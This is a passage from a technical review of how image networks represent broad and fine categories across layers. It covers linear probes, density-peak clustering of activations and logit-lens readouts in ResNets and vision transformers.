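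In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization* (OOD means "out of distribution"), Uselis and Oh (2025) trained linear classifiers on the intermediate layers of published ResNets and vision transformers and tested them under several kinds of distribution shift. Their most relevant dataset is Waterbirds, where the task is to classify the bird in a picture as a land bird or a water bird. The background usually matches the bird, so a classifier can get most pictures right by detecting water. Uselis and Oh therefore scored each classifier on the group where it did worst, such as water birds on land.

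They counted a ResNet as eight layers before the final classifier. Probes trained on examples from the shifted data scored 94.0% on layer 7 and 93.9% on layer 8. When they trained the probes only on the network's original training pictures, where background and bird usually agree, layer 7 scored 86.7% and layer 8 scored 79.4%. Both layers therefore contained enough information to identify the bird, but when a probe could use either the bird or the background, it relied more on the misleading background at layer 8.

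One possible explanation for an early "animal" readout is that the probe detects grass or something else that often appears with animals. Probes on late layers can rely on such shortcuts too. At least on Waterbirds, the background misled the probe on the last layer more easily than the probe on an earlier layer. Experiments therefore need a background control at every layer.

The advantage of middle layers varies a lot. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the worst-group score rose from 56.0% at the last layer to 82.0% at the best earlier one, again with probes trained only on the original data. On altered versions of ImageNet, the gains were only about 2 points for silhouettes and for pictures whose shape and texture conflict, 0.91 for ImageNet-A and 0.34 for ImageNet-R. Vision transformers gained less than ResNets when the probes were trained on plenty of shifted examples, and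 on one dataset they lost 0.2 points. Uselis and Oh also compared the last layer with the best of several earlier ones, which slightly favours the earlier layers, although they usually chose the best layer using separate pictures.

To find out why the last layer does worse, they measured how far the test pictures of a group lie from its training pictures in each layer:

sensitivity = |1 − D(training, test) / D(training, training)|

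D is the mean squared distance between pairs of pictures. A score of 0 means that new pictures are no further from the training pictures than the training pictures are from one another. For rare groups, such as blond men in CelebA, the score was low in the middle layers and highest in the last. The last layer had apparently overfitted to the few training examples of these groups, so new examples were further from them.

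In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) argue that probes do worse on late layers mainly because of distribution shift. They were responding to an earlier claim that middle layers are best only in vision models trained to predict an image piece by piece. The experiments behind that claim used only ImageNet, which the models had already seen in training. Odonnat and colleagues took a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21k and probed it on 11 other datasets, including pictures of flowers and pets, sketches, and several sets of deliberately corrupted photographs. They then trained the whole network further on each dataset and probed it again.

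Without the extra training, the late layers got worse as the shift grew, but with it, the last layers were the best on every dataset. This comparison has two weaknesses. Odonnat and colleagues had no direct measure of the shift, so they ranked datasets by how well the further-trained network did on them, and a dataset could therefore rank as more shifted just because its pictures were difficult. The extra training also trains the last layer to separate the same classes that the probe tests, so one would expect that layer to do well whether or not the pictures were unfamiliar.

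Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 90,000 probes on 15 vision models and 18 datasets in a larger follow-up, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*. In one experiment, they trained the probe on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and tested it on the same dataset with increasing amounts of noise, blur, snow or lost contrast. The classes stayed the same, so any change in the results had to come from the pictures. As the corruption got worse, the best layer moved earlier in the network, and the best readout's advantage over the last block's output grew.

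Their other main result is less convincing. Across datasets, the gain from choosing the best readout correlated at 0.87 with difficulty. But they defined difficulty as the average error of the last-layer probe, and a probe that is already right 99.7% of the time has almost no room to improve, so some correlation would appear for that reason alone.

For ordinary ImageNet classifiers tested on ImageNet pictures, the exact class is still easiest to read at the end of the network, as Alain and Bengio found. With sketches or noisy photographs, accuracy on the exact class may peak at an earlier layer and then decline, and the gap between the depths at which broad categories and exact classes are easiest to read could differ from the gap on clean photographs. These experiments can't show whether "animal" stays readable deeper into the network than "Pembroke" when images are corrupted, because they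 score each dataset with a single set of labels.

### Where in a layer to attach the probe

So far a "layer" has meant one vector per picture, but each block in a vision transformer contains several steps, and researchers can attach a probe after any of them. In their two papers, Odonnat and colleagues compared eight such points, including the block's output (the usual choice) and the inner activations of the small network that processes each token.

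In the first paper, which used a single model, classifiers trained on the best layer's inner activations reached 85.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.1% for the best block output. With one kind of noise added, the inner activations did better, at 63.4% compared with 59.8%. In the follow-up, the inner activations gave the best result for 64.8% of the 270 pairs of model and dataset, and the block output for only 5.9%. The follow-up averaged the image tokens, while the first paper used the class token, which may explain some of the disagreement. The inner activations also contain about four times as many numbers as the block output, which probably helps more with a thousand classes than with two.

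A two-layer gap between "animal" and "Pembroke" could shrink or grow if the researcher moved both probes to another point in the block. None of the coarse and fine comparisons described here checks this. Researchers should also check whether the gap depends on probing the class token or the image tokens, since a probe might be able to detect an animal from the patches it covers several blocks before that information reaches the class token.

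In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Ciernik, Morik and colleagues (2026) use every layer instead of choosing one. Their probe receives the class token and the averaged image tokens from each layer and learns how much weight to give them. Over 20 datasets it beat a standard linear probe on the last layer by an average of 5.54 percentage points, though part of that gain may come from the probe itself, which is more powerful than a linear classifier. The learned weights were larger for late layers on natural photographs and for intermediate layers on specialised material. Training one such probe on "animal or not" and another on dog breeds, with the same pictures, would give a second, rough estimate of where each kind of information is easiest to use. It wouldn't show the depth at which each first emerges, because a probe may give little weight to an early layer that contains "animal" if a later one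 contains it more clearly.

### More than two levels

Several levels, including "dog" and "mammal", lie between "Pembroke" and "animal". If categories become readable from the broadest to the narrowest, "mammal" should become readable after "animal" and before "dog". The layer-by-layer comparisons by Malashin and colleagues and by Ben-Shaul and colleagues each cover only two levels, so they can't show this progression.

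*The LLM Bottleneck* (2025) covers more category levels but fewer layers. It tests Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that combines an image network with a language model, using a separate linear classifier for each level of a biological taxonomy. The classifiers read the model at only three points: the output of the image network, the output of the component that passes images to the language model, and the last layer of the language model. On plants, the classifiers reached only 65% accuracy at the finest level, which has 4,271 classes with ten training pictures each. The paper did not test the layers inside the image network, where an order from "plant" to species would have to appear.

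Work since 2025 still does not seem to include the full experiment, with a probe for every level at every layer and random groups for comparison. It would take little compute, because all levels use the same activations and a researcher would need to save them only once.

### Comparison with people

In *How Deep is the Feature Analysis underlying Rapid Visual Categorization?* (2016), Eberhardt, Cader and Serre showed people photographs very briefly and asked whether each contained an animal. They also trained classifiers to answer the same question using features from different stages of three deep networks. The classifiers' accuracy increased with depth, and those trained on the highest stages were more accurate than people. But people's decisions, including their mistakes, agreed best with those of classifiers trained on the intermediate stages. The rise in accuracy fits Malashin and colleagues'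 findings better than Alsallakh and colleagues', because animals kept getting easier to detect well past the early layers.

That experiment had no fine categories. Macé and colleagues compared broad and fine categories in people in a 2009 paper subtitled *You Spot the Animal Faster than the Bird*. Their participants took roughly 40 to 65 milliseconds longer to detect a bird or a dog than to detect an animal. But when the non-bird pictures contained no animals, people detected birds as fast as they detected animals. So at least part of the delay came from having to reject similar alternatives, which is also why it is harder for a probe to separate Pembroke from Cardigan corgis than animals from artifacts.

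Psychologists disagree about whether people generally recognise the broad category first. In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch and colleagues found that people confirm that something is a dog faster than they confirm that it is an animal, and textbooks long treated this as the normal order. Mack and Palmeri (2015) found that very short exposures favoured "animal" and longer ones favoured "dog". The advantage for "animal" also disappeared when the category people had to look for changed unpredictably from one picture to the next. The human order therefore depends on the task, so it isn't independent evidence that a network should represent "animal" first.

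## How images group together without labels

A linear probe can only find a distinction that a researcher has already labelled. In clustering, the researcher first looks for groups of images that lie close together in a layer, then checks which labels those groups contain. If the images in a middle layer fall into animals and artifacts without labels, the explanation can't be that "animal" is easier to predict than "Pembroke".

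Doimo and colleagues did this with ResNet152 and their 90,000 ImageNet pictures from the network's training data, 300 from each of 300 randomly chosen classes. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025), a thesis dated 2022 and posted three years later, repeats the study and extends it to other networks.

### Counting neighbours of the same class

Their simplest measurement, neighbourhood overlap, takes the k pictures nearest to each picture in a layer and counts how many share its label:

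χ = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/k) Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ·Gᵢⱼ

N is the number of pictures. Aᵢⱼ is 1 if picture j is among the k nearest to picture i, and 0 otherwise. Gᵢⱼ is 1 if the two pictures have the same label, and 0 otherwise. With k = 30, an overlap of 0.10 means on average three of a picture's 30 nearest neighbours have its label. Replacing G with the A of another layer gives the fraction of neighbours the two layers share.

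In ResNet152, the overlap with the class labels was only 0.10 at layer 142, then rose to 0.72 over the next nine layers. The neighbours also changed abruptly. Up to layer 142, each layer kept about 95% of the previous layer's neighbours, and replacing half of them took 20 to 30 layers. At layer 142, a single step replaced 45%. Doimo and colleagues compare this to nucleation, in which small ordered clusters form in a liquid and then grow.

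With an overlap of 0.10, a picture at layer 142 had about 30 times as many neighbours from its own class as it would by chance. Each picture shares its class with only 299 of the other 89,999, so random positions would give an overlap of about 0.003. The layer therefore already contained a good deal of information about exact classes.

### How to find a density peak

To find groups without relying on labels, Doimo and colleagues used a method from *Automatic topography of high-dimensional data sets by non-parametric Density Peak clustering* (d'Errico, Facco and colleagues, 2018). The method treats a layer's activation space as a landscape whose height at each point is the density of pictures there. A group of similar pictures forms a hill, whose top is a density peak.

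The calculation starts with the density around each picture i:

ρᵢ = k / (N·ω·rᵢᵈ)

Here rᵢ is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, and ω is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. The closer the neighbours, the higher the density. The exponent d is the intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which the pictures vary. A layer can produce around 100,000 numbers per picture, but Doimo puts the intrinsic dimension typically between 10 and 100, because the activations lie on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space.

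A picture is a peak if it has a higher density than all its k neighbours and isn't among the neighbours of any denser picture. Every other picture joins the same group as the nearest denser picture. Following these links from any picture leads through increasingly dense pictures to a peak.

The next step is to find the borders between groups, where pictures from one group lie close to pictures from another. The picture on a border where the density is highest is the saddle point, like the highest pass between two hills. If the density there is nearly as high as at a group's peak, the two groups are hardly separate.

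Random variation in a finite sample also creates small bumps, so the last step merges peaks that aren't statistically distinct. A peak merges with its neighbour if

log ρ(peak) − log ρ(saddle) < 2Z·√((4k + 2) / (k(k + 1)))

The square root estimates the error in the logarithm of a density, and Z sets how strict the test is. With k = 30 and Z = 1.6, the value Doimo gives, a peak is kept only if it is a little more than three times as dense as the saddle. In an older version of the method, the user chose the peaks, which *DADApy* (2022), a paper on software for this kind of analysis, calls an obvious source of errors.

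d'Errico and colleagues tested their method on 60,000 handwritten digits. The clusters agreed well with the true digits, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, although one cluster mixed fours with nines and another mixed ones, twos and sevens. But the digits had an intrinsic dimension of only 8. In higher dimensions a sample easily becomes too sparse, and d'Errico and colleagues warn that researchers then have to accept a looser test and probably some false peaks.

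### From light and dark pictures to single classes

At the input to ResNet152, the pictures form two main groups, roughly the light ones and the dark ones. This division doesn't help to identify classes, and by layer 34 it has disappeared, leaving a single density peak. In this layer, a few very simple pictures, such as dots or blobs on a plain background, are close to almost all the others, and one of them appears in 75,663 of the 90,000 neighbourhoods. Doimo and colleagues connect this to the intrinsic dimension, which is highest there. The layer may still contain information about animals, because a linear probe can separate two groups even where the density is uniform.

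The two big clusters, one mostly animals and the other mostly artifacts, appear at layer 97 as density peaks, along with some tiny peaks of a few hundred pictures each. The two large peaks still contain 97% of the pictures at layer 142, but they break up soon after. The last column of the table gives the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well the peaks match the 300 classes.

| Layer | What the peaks contain | Same-class neighbours | Match with the 300 classes |
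|---|---|---|---|
| 142 | Mostly animals, mostly artifacts | 0.10 | 0 |
| 145 | First smaller groups, such as spiders and dogs | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 148 | Birds, insects, ships, buildings and some single classes | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 151 | Many single classes | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 153 (output) | Mostly single classes | 0.83 | 0.55 |

One group at layer 145 contains three dog breeds, the Samoyed, the keeshond and the chow. Another contains the beach wagon, the convertible and the minivan. By layer 148, the iPod, the piggy bank and the beer bottle have peaks of their own, while other peaks still combine several similar classes. So some exact classes separate in earlier layers than others, much as GoogLeNet recognised the ping-pong ball best in its intermediate layers.

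Neighbouring pictures also begin to share a class before the density peaks match the classes. At layer 148, half of a picture's neighbours already belong to its class, but the match between peaks and classes is only 0.12. Pictures of one breed can lie close together without a sparse enough gap around them to form a separate peak. Because peaks form after pictures begin to group by class, the order in which peaks appear may exaggerate how late the exact classes develop.

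Doimo and colleagues describe the final result as approximately one peak per class. For ResNet152, the thesis reports 229 peaks for the 300 classes in one analysis and 354 in another. In the first analysis, the most common class in each peak made up 89.9% of it on average, excluding ten small peaks.

### Scoring the peaks against the labels

The adjusted Rand index compares two ways of grouping the same pictures, here by peak and by label. It looks at every pair of pictures and asks whether the two groupings agree, either by putting both pictures together or by putting them in different groups. If R is the share of pairs on which they agree, and E is the share expected by chance, the index is

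(R − E) / (1 − E)

A high score requires each peak to contain a single label and each label to stay in a single peak.

From layer 97 to layer 142, the index for animals and artifacts reaches only 0.22. If the two peaks are equally large and a share p of each belongs to its main group (animals or artifacts), the index is about (2p − 1)², so 0.22 corresponds to a p of about 0.73. Roughly a quarter of the images in each peak would then belong to the other group, compared with half under random sorting. Doimo and colleagues didn't check whether backgrounds or textures would match the two peaks better than these categories do.

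As the peaks split, the index for animals and artifacts falls to 0. This doesn't necessarily mean the network has lost the distinction, because the index also drops whenever two animals end up in different peaks. If each of the 300 classes had its own peak, with no mistakes, no animal would share a peak with an artifact. The index for animals and artifacts would still be only about 0.007, because nearly all pairs of animals would be in different peaks.

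The number of peaks also limits the index for the 300 classes. With only two large peaks, that index can't get much above 0.007, even if the peaks separate animals from artifacts perfectly and no class is split between them. So it has to be close to 0 at layer 142, however much information about exact classes the layer contains. The later rise to 0.55 is evidence that the peaks come to match the classes, since splitting the peaks at random would leave the index near 0. But one curve falls while the other rises mostly because of the number of peaks.

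Other measurements show that the broad distinction is still present at the end of the network. Doimo and colleagues merged the final peaks step by step, starting with those that had the highest saddles between them, and drew the result as a tree without giving the method a hierarchy of categories. Among the animals, the tree first divides mammals from the rest, then separates groups such as dogs, reptiles and birds, and places similar dog breeds closest together.

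Neighbourhood overlap isn't affected by split peaks, so it is a better test of whether the distinction between animals and objects survives. Doimo measured it at the last layer of a ResNet152 during training. After one pass through the training data, 90% of a picture's neighbours were on the same side of this distinction as the picture itself. But the index for the same distinction stayed low throughout training.

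### How much depends on the pictures and the method

The network had trained on all 90,000 pictures, so the late rise in the match with exact classes would probably be smaller on held-out pictures. Memorised labels are less likely to explain the two broad peaks, which appear much earlier and match their labels only loosely. Only repeating the analysis on new pictures could settle this.

The number of peaks also depends on how one estimates density. For the input pictures, a fixed k of 30 gave four peaks, two of which contained most of the pictures. When Doimo let k vary from picture to picture, he found 49. An untrained ResNet152 had around 50 to 100 peaks at the depths he analysed, and in its first two blocks it had more than the trained network. Peaks alone are therefore not evidence of learning, so one has to look at which pictures they contain and how that changes with depth.

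The abrupt change after layer 142 seems to need a complicated set of classes. Doimo and colleagues also trained ResNet152 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on handwritten digits that they had shrunk and moved to random positions. On both, the overlap with the labels began to grow at layer 34 and rose more gradually. On ordinary handwritten digits, it was already 0.78 at the input and reached 1 by layer 34. They suggest that the network needs fewer steps to separate the classes in these datasets because they lack ImageNet's many levels of categories. They didn't test ImageNet subsets with the same number of classes but different hierarchies, so the number of classes could also explain the difference.

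Even on ImageNet, whether the change looks sudden depends on the measure. Linear CKA, a common way to compare how two layers arrange the same pictures, is mostly sensitive to large-scale structure. By this measure, ResNet152's layers become steadily more similar to its output from early on. A version of CKA that considers only very close neighbours shows a sharp change near the end, and the narrower the range, the sharper the change. Both results can be right, because the overall arrangement, including the rough division into animals and artifacts, could develop gradually while each picture's closest neighbours change late and quickly.

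Doimo's linear probes on the same pictures also improved gradually. Their accuracy levelled off around layer 124 for animals and objects, but only after layer 151 for the 300 classes. These accuracies aren't corrected for chance or random groups. They support the same order, with broad categories before exact classes, but they don't support the idea that the exact classes appear suddenly.

### Other networks

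The 2020 paper applied the full peak analysis only to ResNet152. It also measured neighbourhood overlap in several other convolutional networks and found a steep rise near the end of each. The thesis adds peak analyses of AlexNet and VGG19, two older convolutional networks. Both have a single peak through most of their convolutional layers and several peaks only near the end. In AlexNet, the peaks mix many classes even at the output, where the index for exact classes is just 0.05.

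VGG19 comes closer to ResNet152. At one late layer, its pictures form two large groups. One has 29,480 pictures, 70% of them animals, and the other has 42,225, 57% of them objects. The second group has only a slightly higher share of objects than ImageNet as a whole, where about 55% of pictures show artifacts. The next pooling step shrinks the activations, and the index for the broad categories drops there because the two groups move closer together without mixing and the method merges them into one.

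The vision transformer in the thesis has 24 blocks, and Doimo used only its class token. Its density peaks develop more gradually and begin in the middle of the network. After block 7, two groups split off, one of about 7,000 pictures (80% animals) and one of about 11,000 (90% animals), but another 40,000 pictures remain in a mixed group. The index for animals and objects reaches a maximum of about 0.11, half the value for ResNet152. Some peaks consist of a single class almost as soon as the density has more than one peak. By block 12, about 40% of a picture's neighbours belong to its class.

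Unlike ResNet152, the transformer doesn't go through a long stage with only two broad density peaks. Doimo still concludes that it captures general concepts before detailed ones. His linear probes support this, since accuracy levels off around block 11 for animals and objects and around block 18 for exact classes. But the two stages overlap considerably in the density peaks.

Doimo also analysed iGPT, a transformer that learns to predict the next pixel and never receives class labels. Its peaks don't match either set of labels at any depth. Around layer 20, however, 35% of a picture's neighbours belong to its class, almost as many as at AlexNet's output. Most of the medium-sized groups there are more than 95% animals or more than 95% objects. By the last layer, the overlap with the classes has fallen to 0. Some grouping by category can therefore develop without labels, but it doesn't last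 to the final layer of a network trained to predict pixels.

*Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (Mahaut and Baroni, 2026) provides a looser check on held-out pictures. It compares a vision transformer, iGPT, ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional network) and DINOv2 (a transformer trained without class labels). Mahaut and Baroni took a photograph of a sporting dog and found its nine nearest neighbours among 100,000 pictures at three depths in each network. In the early layers, the neighbours shared a green background, often a lawn. In the middle layers, they were four-legged mammals, often dogs and often in the same pose. In the late layers of every network except iGPT, they were all dogs, many of the same breed, and they no longer needed to share the lawn, especially in ConvNeXt.

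This fits the order in ResNet152, but the evidence comes from one dog and a handful of other examples, and Mahaut and Baroni didn't look for density peaks. A broader measurement supports their observation about backgrounds. They sorted pictures by simple properties such as warm colours or rough texture. In the early layers, more than 48% of a picture's neighbours shared at least one of its properties, compared with about 15% by chance. The share fell in the late layers of the two classifiers but stayed high in DINOv2 and iGPT.

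They also found that ConvNeXt doesn't change smoothly with depth. A probe for a single class could have perfect accuracy at one layer, fall to 50% for the next few, and then recover. In such a network, the first layer at which a class becomes readable is a poor summary of how the class's representation develops.

Images in a middle layer can group by background or pose, not only by category. *Cluster Paths* (2025) grouped 150,000 ImageNet pictures by their activations in a vision transformer and had a language model name some of the groups. The names included "clear-sky backdrop" and "natural perches" in block 4, and "side-profile animals", "water environments" and "domestic/human-scale objects" in block 8. These are selected examples, and the language model may have made the groups sound more coherent than they are. Even so, the "side-profile animals" group depends on both category and pose,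 and an early grouping by sky or perch could be mistaken for a grouping by "bird".

### Why similar classes separate late

Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, tested how much the similarity between classes, such as two breeds of corgi, affects how well a network separates them. They trained networks on 13 broad categories, each made up of four ImageNet classes, without giving the networks the finer labels. Then they clustered the pictures inside each broad category and checked whether the clusters matched its four ImageNet classes.

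For comparison, Nguyen and Kornblith shuffled the classes among the 13 categories, so that each category contained four mostly unrelated classes. The hidden classes were much easier to recover from the shuffled categories than from the natural ones in both VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and the difference tended to be largest near the end of the network. They suggest that a network can rely on shared features for similar classes but has to learn separate features for classes with little in common.

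This offers a simple explanation for the order in ResNet152. Similar classes start out close together and stay in one peak until the network has separated them well enough. The network doesn't need to identify "animal" first and then use the answer. The same order would also appear if noise shrank from layer to layer. However, Nguyen and Kornblith's training didn't require their networks to separate the hidden classes, while an ordinary ImageNet classifier has to do so by its last layer. Their result is therefore about how hard the classes are to separate, and doesn't show at what depth a classifier trained on exact classes separates them.

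Their measurements also show that probe accuracy and cluster quality can change differently with depth. In ResNet-50, the accuracy of linear probes on the hidden classes rose almost steadily from layer to layer, while cluster quality went up and down. Vision transformers formed less distinct clusters than ResNet-50 did, whereas Doimo found more peaks in his transformer than in ResNet152. The two studies used different transformers, labels and clustering methods, so neither result establishes a general difference between the two kinds of network.

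Nguyen and Kornblith also trained the same network several times from different random starts. The clusters matched the hidden classes about equally well each time, but for most layers, which pictures were grouped together varied a lot from run to run. The broad order that Doimo and colleagues found could therefore be reproducible even if another ResNet152 grouped the Samoyed with different breeds at layer 145.

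## Reading intermediate layers through the model's own output head

Probes and clustering both depend on something the researcher adds to the network, either a new classifier or a rule for grouping pictures. But an image classifier has its own readout, the matrix that turns its last activation into one score per class. In a vision transformer, a researcher can apply this matrix at any depth because the token vectors have the same number of entries throughout. Vilas and colleagues did this in 2023 by adapting the logit lens, a method from research on language models.

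### Applying the last step early

For a token whose vector after block b is x_b, the scores are

p_b = E·x_b

where E is the class matrix. To read a corgi picture at block 8, a researcher multiplies E by the class token from that block and sorts the 1,000 scores. Doing the same with an image token gives a separate ranking for each patch. Neither requires any training.

Most vision transformers also normalise the final activation just before this multiplication. This gives the vector's entries a standard mean and spread, then scales each entry by a learned amount. Vilas and colleagues' formula omits this step. Rescaling the whole vector doesn't change the ranking of the classes, but it does change their probabilities. If every logit doubles, Pembroke's lead over Cardigan grows from 2 to 4, and its probability rises from 0.88 to 0.98. Scaling each entry by its own learned amount can also change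 the ranking. A study that reports probabilities from middle blocks should therefore apply the normalisation at every block.

Training usually applies E only to the class token of the last block, so a middle block may contain the right information in a form that E can't decode. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found this mismatch in language models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens systematically favoured some words over others until the end of the network. Their alternative, the tuned lens, uses a translator for each layer, which is a linear map plus a constant. Each translator is trained so that its output, once passed through the output head, matches the model's final answer as closely as possible. This brings back some of the problems of a probe, because the translator can learn to predict the final answer from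 anything that correlates with it.

A low score from the output head is weak evidence that a layer lacks the information, because the readout can depend heavily on the form of the activations in early layers. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) tested whether a readout could identify the objects in a photograph from the activations of vision-language models. The plain logit lens separated pictures with and without an object well only in late layers. When the activations were first transformed using some of the model's attention weights, the readout worked from layer 0.

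### What the output head finds in vision transformers

Vilas and colleagues tested seven vision transformers on ImageNet-S, a part of ImageNet with outlines of the objects, using five pictures per class. They scored each token by its class identifiability:

r = 1 − rank / |C|

The rank is the number of classes that score higher than the correct one, and |C| is the total number of classes, 1,000 for most of these networks. The score is 1 if the correct class comes first, and a random ranking averages about 0.5.

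Mean identifiability rose over the blocks in all seven networks, for both the class token and the image tokens. In the last block, the correct class ranked first for between 52% and 90% of the image tokens, depending on the network. The network that reached 90% had only 100 classes.

These scores depended on the image tokens exchanging information. When Vilas and colleagues blocked attention between image tokens in ViT-B/32, a 12-block network with 32-pixel patches, the share of tokens with the correct class ranked first fell from 60.73% to 0.12%. When they instead deleted the patches that showed the object, the correct class still ranked first for 38.68% of the remaining background patches, down from 56.24%. Even an exact class can therefore be read from the background, so readings through the output head need a background control, as probes do.

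Vilas and colleagues also compared the output head with linear probes, training one for every token position and layer of ViT-B/32 on ten pictures per class. In some inner layers, the probes identified the class more accurately than the output head did. To see which method found the tokens that mattered to the network's decision, they rated the image tokens with each method, then removed tokens in order of rating and measured the network's accuracy as they went. If the ratings are good, removing the lowest-rated tokens first should do little damage, and removing the highest-rated first should do a lot. With the output-head ratings, the accuracy curve averaged 83.63% when the lowest-rated tokens were removed first and 41.28% when the highest-rated were. The probes' ratings did not significantly predict which tokens mattered.

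This comparison was somewhat uneven. The probes rated a token by how well it identified the class. The output-head ratings used a gradient to estimate how much the class token's score for the correct class would improve if the class token attended more to a given image token. A gradient measures influence more directly, which may explain some of the difference. The result is still a good reason not to treat a probe's accuracy as a measure of what the network uses.

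Reading layers through the output head has a milder form of the same limitation. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining these methods to non-experts, points out that later layers may overwrite a middle layer's top-ranked answer. Later layers may also rely on information that never reaches the top of the ranking.

### What the identifiability score hides

A readout can get a high identifiability score without identifying the exact class. Suppose it recognises dogs perfectly but cannot tell breeds apart, so it ranks the 118 dog classes above all others, in random order. On pictures of dogs, the correct breed then has an average of 58.5 classes above it, for a score of about 0.94, though it ranks first for fewer than 1% of these pictures. A readout that ranked the correct breed first for 88% of the pictures and ordered the classes at random for the rest would also average 0.94.

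Suppose a readout ranks the 398 animal classes first for animal pictures and the other 602 classes first for all other pictures, with random order within each group. Identifiability then averages about 0.80 on animal pictures, 0.70 on the others and 0.74 overall. Mean identifiability could therefore rise from 0.5 to 0.74 from this division alone, and higher still as the groups become narrower. The rising curves that Vilas and colleagues report are consistent with this kind of narrowing, but equally consistent with each block identifying the exact class for a few more pictures.

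Telling the two possibilities apart requires the full distribution of ranks, or at least the mean rank together with the share of pictures whose correct class ranks first. If the correct breed for dog pictures ranked somewhere in the top 118, that would suggest that the layer represents "dog" before the specific breed. If most pictures had either the correct class in first place or a nearly random ranking, the exact class would be appearing all at once.

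### Adding up a group's probabilities

The output head has no row for "dog", but a researcher can apply the softmax to its scores and add up the probabilities of all the dog classes. In the table, a hypothetical picture of a Pembroke on a farm passes through a 12-block network.

| After block | Top class | Pembroke | All dogs | All animals | Dogs, corrected | Animals, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
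| 4 | Doormat, 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 8 | Hay, 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| 11 | Pembroke, 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 12 (output) | Pembroke, 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At block 8, the dog classes together have a probability of 0.61 and the animal classes 0.83. The top class, however, is "hay", with a probability of just 0.07, so the top class alone would suggest that the network had detected the background but not the animal. Identifiability instead overstates how well the network has singled out the breed. Pembroke already scores at least 0.98, because fewer than 19 other classes can have a probability above its 0.05.

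The corrected columns subtract the score each group would get from a uniform guess, 0.118 for dogs and 0.398 for animals. At block 8, the corrected score for animals is (0.83 − 0.398) / (1 − 0.398) = 0.72. The uncorrected animal score of 0.45 at block 4 is barely above the baseline, but without the correction it would look like a nearly even chance of an animal.

A second baseline is the expected total for a random group of 118 classes that includes Pembroke. At block 8 this is 0.05 + 0.95 × 117/999, or 0.16. At block 11 it is 0.60, most of it from Pembroke itself. The dog classes' totals are well above both, at 0.61 for block 8 and 0.96 for block 11.

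A uniform guess is a fair baseline only if the readout doesn't favour some classes regardless of the picture. If block 8 gave animals 0.80 even for fire engines, a score of 0.83 for the corgi would mean very little. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes a similar bias in a vision-language model. On six pictures of cats, the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" on the cats' own patches until about layer 45, while a gradient-based readout could distinguish dogs from cats starting at the first layer. In three models built on Qwen, however, the gradient-based readout had no such advantage in the early layers, and the logit lens worked better in the late ones. A researcher can correct for this kind of bias by subtracting each group's average total over pictures that don't belong to it.

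The totals also depend on the scale of the activations, and therefore on the normalisation step. Shrinking all the logits pushes every class's probability towards 0.001 and the animal total towards 0.398, even though the ranking stays the same. It would be sensible to also report a measure based only on the ranking, such as how often a random animal class outranks a random non-animal class.

A little algebra shows how a layer could favour dogs without favouring any breed. Let e be the row of E for one breed and ē the average of all 118 dog rows. The breed's logit is then

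z = ē·x + (e − ē)·x

The first term is the same for every breed, so it raises or lowers the scores of all dog breeds together. Only the second term distinguishes between breeds. If x makes the first term large and leaves the second near zero, the readout gives all dog breeds similarly high scores. To find out whether later blocks use this shared direction, one would have to remove it from the activations.

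Vilas and colleagues found parts of the network that promote related classes together, though they didn't add up probabilities by group. In each block, the small network that processes tokens individually contains many fixed vectors, and it adds one to a token when it detects a particular pattern. Multiplying these vectors by E shows which classes each one promotes. In block 11 of ViT-B/32, one vector mainly promotes the dog breeds groenendael, Scotch terrier, Afghan hound, flat-coated retriever and Newfoundland. Other vectors promote lizards, balls or guns.

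These selected examples come from the second-to-last block, so the network still adds information about groups very late. The groups don't always match WordNet's. Most of the dogs in that list are typically black, so the vector may respond to black fur as much as to dogs. In ViT-B/16, a vector for guinea pigs, beavers, hares and hamsters also promotes the catamaran class.

### Which place in the ranking settles first

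Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Beyond the Top-1*, used the output head to study the order in which the places in the final ranking settle. A place settles at the first layer from which the same class holds it through the final layer.

The experiment used 5,000 pictures from CIFAR-10 and ViT-L/16, a transformer with 24 blocks and the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and read only the class token. The analysis included only pictures whose top-ranked class settled within the first 85% of the layers, which left enough later layers to study. On average, the top-ranked class settled first, then the second-ranked, and so on down to the fifth.

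For individual pictures this order is only a tendency. Lioubashevski and colleagues compared every pair of places and calculated

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C counts the pairs that settled in the expected order and D counts the rest, including ties. The average for ViT-L/16 was 0.149, which means that about 57% of pairs followed the order. That was more than they got by shuffling the layers at random, but far from a strict sequence.

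They found a weaker version of the same order in an untrained copy of GPT2-XL with random weights, where τ averaged 0.082. An untrained model has learned no categories, so something simpler must cause at least part of the order. One candidate is the size of the gaps between scores. If 1,000 scores follow a bell curve, the gap between first and second is on average roughly twice the gap between second and third, and the gaps keep shrinking further down. Each block makes a limited change to the residual stream, which is less likely to reverse a large gap than a small one. First place would then tend to settle first in almost any network of this kind.

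Lioubashevski and colleagues prefer another explanation, that the network determines one place at a time and moves to the next when a kind of switch flips. They trained a simple classifier to tell from a layer's activation which of the first five places the network was working on. For ViT-L/16 it was right 63.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. They also took pairs of pictures with the same final top class, which settled much earlier in one picture than in the other, and copied the early picture's activation into the next layer of the late one. When the activation came from the layer where the early picture's top class had settled, or from a later layer, the late picture's top class often settled immediately. Activations from earlier layers almost never had this effect.

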